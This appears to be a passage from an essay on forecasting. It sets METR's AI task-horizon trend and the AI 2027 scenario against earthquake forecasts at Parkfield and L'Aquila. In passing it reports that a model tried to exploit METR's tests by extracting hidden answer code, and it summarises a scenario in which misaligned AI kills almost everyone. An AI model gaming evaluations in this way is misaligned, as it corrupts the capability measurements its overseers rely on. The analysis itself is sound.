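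When METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date, the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's data from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months. Growth has since been faster:

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon |
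|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the first table because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the last figure and gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. The table's figures match that rate, since the horizon grew from 3.6 minutes to 40 hours, a little over nine doublings, in 34 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

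### What happens in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario written by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, and another author, Eli Lifland, summarised it in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2027 these systems are close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals OpenBrain's model. Over the rest of the year the systems improve themselves until they are far better than the best people at every mental task. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and manages to build AI systems that do what people want.

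AI 2027 accompanies its story with a numerical forecast of when AI would automate programming. One method was to extend METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In a central run of the model that matched the story's pace, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Growth in such runs is faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

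But the authors already had their date and used the extrapolation mostly to explain it. They wrote a first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and METR published the trend only a month before the finished scenario came out. Lifland said that the numerical timelines forecast came late in the project and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes.

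### The scenario and the authors' probabilities

When AI 2027 came out, its team agreed that 2027 was at or near the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had already slipped past 2027. They meant something weaker than a firm prediction, though someone who reads AI 2027 as one will count it as a failure if 2027 passes quietly.

The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 25%. A story set in the most likely year will usually have the wrong date.

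The details are less likely still. Lifland put the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He defended including unlikely events by arguing that some always happen. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). A story that picked the most likely outcome every month would include too few of these events. This is a good reason to write the scenario as they did, but it means that readers can score only the separate claims and the authors' published probabilities, not the story as a whole.

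### The authors' own grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It used a "pace of progress" multiplier, in which 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as the scenario.

Take SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in software projects. The scenario started from a score of 72% and had it reach 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain by the expected one gives

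(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

so on this item progress went at about a fifth of the scenario's pace. The answer is very sensitive to the starting point. Aaron Staley, commenting in the thread that tdo started, said that the best score when AI 2027 came out was about 64%. From there the actual gain was 10.5 points out of an expected 21, a multiplier of 0.5. The miss itself is clear either way, and respondents to a separate forecasting survey also expected too much of this test.

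The authors' headline figure of about 65% was an average over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule and which they thought was a poorer guide to what AI can do.

This choice moves the date by several months. The scenario's rapid phase begins around January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the phase begins in December 2027. At 84%, they become 25, and it begins in May 2027. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later, so they put the rapid phase between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

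The AI 2027 project reported two results for task length, each measured against a different forecast curve. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's April 2025 model. But the graph shown to readers contained an error, and the horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. The erroneous curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes in August. The first figure is the right one for checking the model, and the second for checking what the public was told.

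Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a stake in the result, but they also know what their predictions meant. When asked about his 90% claim, Amodei settled on the reading under which it had come true. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, led with the lowest of its three averages and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative item.

The verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule is weaker. One prediction, about how companies train a model to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out, as the authors admit. Another was that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer occur in ordinary use. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors left that prediction undecided because users had partly provoked Grok, and a footnote in the scenario had excluded behavior that users provoked. An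 outside judge with written criteria might have ruled the prediction wrong.

The grading also lacked a reference forecast. A pace of 65% measures how far the world is behind the scenario, but not whether the scenario was more accurate than extending the trends of early 2025. A forecaster who expected progress at half its actual speed would have been wrong by a similar amount in the other direction.

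### Higher grades and moving medians

By July 2026 the authors had raised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the items and the method of averaging. Progress had sped up, but the items had also changed. The authors dropped some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and with them the SWE-bench miss, as well as the predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been on schedule. The August figure is therefore not directly comparable with the February one, and it isn't obvious which way the changes pushed the average. By their own account, the largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and China had not consolidated its AI companies as it does in the story.

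The authors' medians moved too, first later and then earlier:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 (superhuman coder) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | |

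An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The superhuman AI researcher is harder than either, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last revision was therefore larger than the difference between the dates.

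AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. To see what such choices do, suppose the current 80% horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours:

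| Horizon needed | Doubling time now | Wait if doublings stay regular | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 months | 40 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 months | 29 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 60 months | 38 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 months | 27 months |

The wait for AI to reach the horizon needed ranges from a little over two years to almost six. METR's data can narrow down the doubling time, but they can't be used to determine what horizon is needed, and they can't yet show whether the doublings will keep getting shorter.

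By August the authors also thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder, and they added two other methods. One uses company revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, guessed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and set the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters, because he had guessed the inputs to all three methods and the authors conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

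FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the same models in April 2025 but reached a later date, 2032, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial priorities and government intervention to slow progress. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that the AI 2027 team moved towards 2032 during 2025, and that two of them then moved back towards earlier dates. Partly because events had begun to resemble the scenario, FutureSearch moved its own median earlier, but only by a year.

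Some of these resemblances are close. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and Anthropic said much the same of Mythos Preview. Others count as matches only within a wide window, as many of the VAN group's hits did. The scenario has "AI safety sympathizers" sidelined or fired in May 2027, and FutureSearch matched this to the US government's blacklisting of an entire company, Anthropic, in February 2026. FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure how many details were right.

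### The November 2026 revision

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

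If a report describes an event that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the report is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong, partly because several simple extrapolations also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. However, METR's estimate was imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI would account for a multiplier of only about 1.2. The published study was also heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

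AI progress is about a year behind the AI 2027 scenario when measured by task length, though it is five months ahead by the other measure. AI 2027's central run had the 80% horizon at three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November the best measured 50% horizon was about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it is seven or eight hours. Reaching 120 hours would take four more doublings, or more than a year at the current rate. This is a rough calculation, and METR's public figures leave out stronger models that companies have.

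Frequent revision is good practice, but it makes forecasters harder to score. If AI automates its own research in 2027, people will remember the scenario's title and the November forecast. The record should also include the January 2026 medians of late 2029 and early 2032, just as M8's record should include the expired versions of its California alarm.

### Tests that keep changing

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI 2027 team once called METR's task-length measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". How far an extrapolation can be trusted depends on whether the measurements mean the same thing from year to year.

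In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. It then tested some older models again:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new tasks, weak models looked weaker and strong ones stronger, so progress between them looked faster even though the models had not changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, and the new doubling time is within the old margin of error. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines in April partly because they had switched to the new version.

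Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the change of scale using seven models tested on both the old and new tasks. If the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model that once had eight times another's horizon would now have about 12 times (8^1.206). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131, so the change of scale can account for most of the apparent speedup. But seven models is a small sample, and the interval barely excludes 1.

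Costa's audit covered 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found two further gaps. The first affects the many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, who link capability to the computing power used in training. They need both figures for the same system, but only seven systems had them. None of the 35 systems with openly published weights had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no public estimate of training compute. The second gap is that 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements came from METR. Costa calculated that this is about equivalent to relying equally on 1.85 sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, all 52 results will share the bias. The 62 systems were hand-picked, so these proportions may not hold for AI research in general.

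Each doubling of task length may also not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons took less improvement than it seemed to. The later growth was on tasks where difficulty rose faster, which is a problem for anyone who expected growth to slow down.

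METR's measurements are least certain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and from May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also complicates the results. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's many attempts to exploit the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks.

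In November METR extended the series with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. AI would need to be good at this kind of work too in order to take over research, but the horizon mostly measures tasks that a computer can mark.

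### How much the errors matter

An error that scales every time horizon equally has little effect on a forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would move a forecast by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend itself.

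The gap between tests and ordinary work is a bigger problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research with METR horizons estimated from the models' other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 curve was more than 110 times too high for both. A constant gap of 33 times would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and test results will become a worse guide to when AI can automate research.

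### A forecast of a slowdown

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a slowdown at least as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Such a curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and its steepest point, the inflection, is halfway up. They found that the inflection had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

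This can be tested. The best models from around that date had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours on METR's old tasks. If that was halfway, the ceiling would be three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached almost five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also offered a more careful model that multiplied two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that companies began to train in 2024. Its forecast was similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then reached a plateau. The plateau has not come. Horizons had passed 16 hours by June and reached about a work week by the autumn. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had judged their curves only on the data used to fit them, which is a retrospective test. They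 said their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. They asked others to check the competing models against later data, and both S-curves did badly on that check.

The old exponential also gave forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, and the autumn figure is about 40 hours. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall back from tenfold a year during 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November.

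Some optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours.

### The Parkfield comparison

METR's trend is based on dozens of models. Unlike the Parkfield line, it continued to hold after it was published, and most new models have been above the original line. The growth is visible without leaving out models that don't fit, whereas Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake.

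Parkfield's measurements are easier to compare over time than METR's. A magnitude 6 earthquake in 2004 was the same kind of event as one in 1966. Changes in how seismologists calculated magnitudes misled some of them, but others could find the error by going back to the records. METR can repeat an old measurement only while the old model is still available, and it did so for 14 of 33 models. Because METR supplies most of the data, few others can check it independently.

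The AI forecast also extends its pattern further than the earthquake forecast did. Bakun and Lindh needed only one more interval like the earlier ones. A forecaster going from a horizon of a work week to the automation of AI research has to extend the trend to tasks that hardly anyone has timed, and then decide what length of task would count as automation, which more data on short tasks will not settle.

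## False alarms and false reassurance at L'Aquila

A forecaster who expects an event too early may cause people to prepare for nothing. One who says it isn't coming may persuade them to give up precautions they would otherwise have taken. People in the central Italian city of L'Aquila heard both kinds of claim in early 2009:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Small earthquakes become more frequent, and some schools evacuate |
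| February 17 | Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, raises a false alarm |
| March 30 | Giuliani raises another false alarm, and a magnitude 4.1 earthquake shakes the city |
| March 31 | Government experts meet in L'Aquila, and an official says publicly that there is no danger |
| April 5, about 11 p.m. | Magnitude 3.9 earthquake |
| April 6, 3:32 a.m. | Magnitude 6.3 earthquake |

The last earthquake killed more than 300 people and destroyed about 20,000 buildings or made them uninhabitable. An Italian court later found seven men who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter. The prosecutor had not charged them with failing to predict the earthquake, though many scientists abroad thought that was the charge.

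### The radon alarms

Radon is a radioactive gas that constantly seeps from rock containing uranium. Cracking rock releases more of it, so a rise in radon might warn of an earthquake. Researchers have looked for such rises since 1966, when the level in groundwater rose sharply near the site of an earthquake in Tashkent. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting cites a survey of 125 reports of radon changes, linked to 86 earthquakes. But only about 10% of all recorded radon anomalies came before an earthquake, so if every anomaly had raised an alarm, about nine in ten alarms would have been false. The warning time ranged from hours to months, and distant instruments often recorded changes that closer ones missed.

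Giuliani had set up four home-made detectors around L'Aquila and believed that radon levels fluctuate in the 24 hours before an earthquake. He posted his readings online and gave predictions to journalists, according to *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011), a report in *Nature*. Giuliani says that on March 30 civil protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and barred him from making public statements.

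After the April earthquake, The Guardian called Giuliani "The Man Who Predicted An Earthquake". The international commission interviewed him that May and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake. He had no numerical procedure to back up the link he claimed between radon and earthquakes. Even a correct alarm would have been weak evidence for the method, because it would have come during a burst of earthquakes, as some of the VAN group's hits did.

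### What the experts said and what people heard

Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Department of Civil Protection, responded to the growing fear by calling a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, an expert panel that advises the government. The panel usually met behind closed doors in Rome, but this time it met in L'Aquila, with nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists present, and finished within an hour.

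Someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one that levelled the city in 1703. Enzo Boschi, the head of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), called this unlikely in the short term but said "the possibility cannot be totally excluded", according to the minutes. The panel concluded there was no reason to call a series of small earthquakes a "sure precursor" of a strong one.

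The public heard something much more comforting from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Department of Civil Protection:

| Subject | In the meeting | In public |
|---|---|---|
| A large earthquake | Unlikely soon, but possible | "No danger" |
| The small earthquakes | Not a sure sign of a large one | "Favourable", because they were discharging energy |
| What people should do | Hardly discussed | Stay calm |

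When a journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a local red, Montepulciano. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* explains that he recorded his best-known interview a few hours before the panel met, although it was broadcast afterwards, so he could not have been reporting the panel's conclusions. His lawyer said that he was a hydraulic engineer who had only repeated what the scientists told him. Two of the scientists told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea that the swarm was discharging energy. The minutes don't mention that idea, but they were prepared only after the earthquake, so its absence is not conclusive.

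The idea that the swarm made a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy is wrong, whoever it came from. Each step in magnitude multiplies an earthquake's energy by about 32, so two steps multiply it by about 1,000. On the moment magnitude scale, the swarm's largest earthquake, on March 30, was a 4.3, and the April 6 earthquake was a 6.3. It would therefore take about 1,000 earthquakes like the one on March 30 to release as much energy as the one on April 6, and the swarm had only one that large. Because earthquakes cluster, the swarm was a reason for more concern.

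The panel's own wording was accurate but easy to misunderstand. A swarm can make a large earthquake 100 times as likely without being a sure sign of one. Someone who hears only that it isn't a sure sign may conclude that the risk hasn't changed, just as someone who hears an AI company call a risk low may conclude that there is none. But Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the panel concluded a swarm did not raise the risk at all, and Physics Today's *News organizations widely report scientists dismay over Italian trial result* quotes an account in which officials said so at the press conference. If either account is right, the mistake was scientific as well as one of communication.

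De Bernardinis had issued what seismologists call an anti-alarm. Thomas Jordan, the American seismologist who chaired the international commission, told Hall that the Italian authorities "got trapped in the wrong conversation". Giuliani had made people ask whether an earthquake was coming, and officials answered no. They could have said that the chance was higher than usual but still small, and explained what to do if the ground shook.

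### The families' case

Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, grew up in L'Aquila. Whenever his family felt a tremor at night, his father took everyone to a small square nearby, where the children slept in the car until morning. After the tremor on the evening of April 5, Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to take their nine-year-old daughter outside. They remembered the official reassurances, including the claim that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and stayed inside. The building collapsed a few hours later, killing his wife and daughter.

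Maurizio Cora, a lawyer who lived nearby, gave prosecutors a similar account. His family had gone outside after the tremor on March 30. On April 5 they discussed whether to go out again, recalled what officials had said and decided to stay home. His wife and two daughters died. Vittorini told Hall that the city's old people went outside that night, while those who trusted television, the internet and science stayed in.

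In Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction*, Vittorini said he wanted clear information about the risk, such as which buildings were most likely to collapse, so that people could decide for themselves what to do. The families did not demand that scientists predict earthquakes. Vittorini said everyone knew this one could not be predicted and that evacuating the city was not an option. Some of the information he wanted already existed. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist on the panel, had led a survey of public buildings in southern Italy in 1999. According to the prosecution, it listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila with a medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake.

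This is a strong complaint regardless of the law on manslaughter. Officials had called the meeting to give citizens all the information scientists had about the swarm. Boschi later said its real purpose was to calm people, and the scientists had not understood this at the time. In a 2009 letter to civil protection officials, he wrote that the meeting had not even minimally discussed what actions to take.

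### The trial

The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers, including Boschi and Barberi. Picuti said he knew nobody could predict earthquakes. He accused the seven of neglecting a legal duty to assess the risk, including the weakness of the city's old buildings, and of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". More than 5,000 scientists nevertheless signed an open letter that treated the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake.

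| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The trial court convicts all seven and sentences each to six years in prison |
| November 10, 2014 | The appeal court clears the six experts and cuts De Bernardinis's sentence to two years |
| November 20, 2015 | Italy's highest court confirms both decisions |

The prison sentences from the first trial were two years longer than the prosecutor had requested. The Independent's *Chief scientist quits over jail terms for L'Aquila earthquake experts* reports that the physicist who then headed the Major Risks Commission resigned in protest. The trial judge wrote in a 943-page explanation that the defendants had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso. The appeal court rejected that view of the six experts, and INGV reports that the highest court dismissed the remaining appeals by the prosecution and the families. Physics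 Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) notes that De Bernardinis's conviction stood.

Much of the argument was about causation. The prosecution said that 29 of the people who died had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. The experts' lawyers replied that nobody had proved a clear link between the meeting and what people did that night, and that their clients were not responsible for De Bernardinis's words. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* asks whether the meeting, the press conference or the television interview was supposed to have caused the deaths. The answer matters because most of the experts took part only in the meeting. The article also criticizes the first verdict for relying on collective responsibility, which extended even to Giulio Selvaggi, a seismologist who was not a member of the panel and had only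 accompanied Boschi.

The appeal judges acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 of the 29 deaths but not the other 13, which suggests that they considered each death separately. Nobody can be certain what a family would have done if they had heard different advice, and grief may change how survivors remember a decision. But Vittorini and Cora described a habit they had before the interview, and other people in the city followed it that night, so their account of what they would have done is more credible than most such claims.

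Barberi's lawyer compared the panel's advice to telling someone that flying is the safest way to travel, which would still be right if the plane crashed. This is a good defence of Boschi's statement, because a single earthquake cannot show that "unlikely" was wrong. It does not work for "no danger", which was false on March 31 and would have been false even if no earthquake had followed, although hardly anyone would have noticed.

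Italian officials have also faced legal trouble for false alarms. In 1985 the head of civil protection ordered several villages in Tuscany to evacuate during a swarm. No large earthquake came, and investigators examined whether he had caused a public panic. After the 2012 verdict, Boschi's lawyer predicted in Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* that experts would raise many more false alarms to protect themselves. Boschi himself said that scientists had to "shut up". Neither more false alarms nor silence would give people like Vittorini the information they wanted.

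### A small chance, even after a large increase

The panel had a difficult message to explain. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more within 20 kilometres of where the real one began. In the long run, they expect one about every 1,200 years. The ordinary daily chance is therefore 1/(1,200 × 365), or about 0.0002%. (The article prints 0.002%, but this appears to be a slip, since its own formula gives the lower figure.) These were the estimates just before the earthquake:

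| Method | Chance in one day | Odds | Compared with an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 0.0002% | 1 in 440,000 | 1 |
| ETAS, two versions | 0.005–0.01% | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20 to 45 times |
| Recent rate and sizes of small earthquakes | 0.45% | 1 in 220 | About 2,000 times |

According to ETAS, the standard clustering model, a large earthquake was dozens of times more likely than usual, but the chance of one that day was still no more than 1 in 10,000. The international commission cites a similar calculation for the smaller area where the swarm was concentrated, in which the chance rose about a hundredfold but was still far below 1% a day.

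The much higher figure in the last row comes from a drop in the Gutenberg-Richter b, from 1.0 before the swarm to 0.66 in the last week. The lower b means that an unusually large share of the earthquakes were relatively big. Gulia and colleagues counted earthquakes down to magnitude 1.3, which is five magnitude units below 6.3. One in 10⁵ of these, or one in 100,000, should reach 6.3 when b is 1, compared with one in 10^3.3, or about one in 2,000, when b is 0.66. The change in b alone makes the large earthquake about 50 times as likely.

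Extending a pattern over five steps also magnifies any error. If the true b were 0.71 instead of 0.66, the chance would fall by almost half. The test was retrospective, and it covered a single swarm that everyone knew had ended in disaster. Gulia and colleagues say the method needs testing on many other swarms, including those that led to nothing, and then on future ones, before anyone considers using it in a crisis.

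Other methods gave figures in between or a little higher. One based on past foreshocks gave a 0.8% chance over three days. In 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that about 2% of medium-sized earthquakes in a swarm were followed by a major one within several days. Grandori thought the same was probably true around L'Aquila. On any of these estimates, an evacuation order would have had at least a 98% chance of being a false alarm.

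### When a precaution is worth its cost

A small chance can still justify some precautions. The international commission sets out a simple rule for deciding which. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the earthquake came. Taking it pays on average when

P > C/L

where P is the probability of the earthquake while the precaution is in force. A precaution that costs one ten-thousandth of the loss it prevents is worth taking whenever the chance is above 1 in 10,000.

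In their own calculations for L'Aquila, Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. To turn these into thresholds, imagine a very weak building where the earthquake would kill 10% of the people inside, and a stronger one where it would kill 1%. Leaving the weak building then prevents an expected loss of $100,000 per person if the earthquake comes, and leaving the stronger one prevents $10,000. Suppose also that a family can spend a night in the car at a cost of $5 per person in lost sleep and discomfort:

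| Precaution | Cost per person | Worth it in the weak building above | Worth it in the stronger building above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night in the car | $5 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Cheap evacuation | $20 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Medium evacuation | $50 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Expensive evacuation | $500 | 0.5% | 5% |

One version of ETAS gave a probability of 0.01%. At that level, spending the night in the car is the only precaution worth taking, and only for people in the weak building. At 0.45%, evacuating the weak building makes sense unless it costs close to $500 a person.

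More detailed studies reached similar conclusions. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Gulia and colleagues included the falling b-value and found that the risk three days before the earthquake would have justified spending $50 per person per day to evacuate the most vulnerable type of building.

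The rule supports what Vittorini's father used to do. A night in the car is a small inconvenience, and people did it only after a tremor, when a larger earthquake was more likely than usual. The reassurance discouraged one of the few precautions that could be worth taking at such a low probability. The table also shows why Vittorini wanted to know which buildings were weakest. The threshold for leaving is ten times lower in the weak building than in the stronger one, but a family can't use this without knowing which kind of building they live in.

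The formula is harder to apply in real decisions. People disagree about how to value a life or a medieval church. Officials who raise several false alarms lose credibility, which the formula leaves out unless someone adds it to C. Estimates of P for the day before the earthquake also differed by a factor of up to 90. With so much unsettled, officials can easily justify what they already wanted to do, which is one reason the commission wanted them to set their thresholds before a crisis.

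### Publishing the probabilities

The international commission recommended that Italy publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including when they are low. People would get used to seeing them rise and fall, and an amateur like Giuliani would no longer be making predictions in the absence of official forecasts. Scientists would estimate the probabilities and leave officials to decide what to do about them. Jordan compared the idea to a daily weather report, though he admitted that seismologists understand their "weather" very poorly.

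Short-term forecasting is technically possible, at least for aftershocks. From the morning after the earthquake, INGV produced experimental daily forecasts, and later tests showed that they had tracked the aftershocks with significant skill. By 2014 Italy had its first official system for short-term earthquake forecasting.

Critics replied that such forecasts were ineffective, distracting and even dangerous. Kelin Wang, whose team had reconstructed the Haicheng evacuation, and Garry Rogers stated one objection in the title of their 2014 article, *Earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis*. Nobody can strengthen a house in a week, and people might stop preparing when the forecast probability is low. The Italian record supports this concern. Of the 26 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more in Italy over about 60 years, only six had a foreshock of magnitude 4 or above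 within three days and 10 kilometres. Someone who prepared only after such a foreshock would have been unprepared for the other 20.

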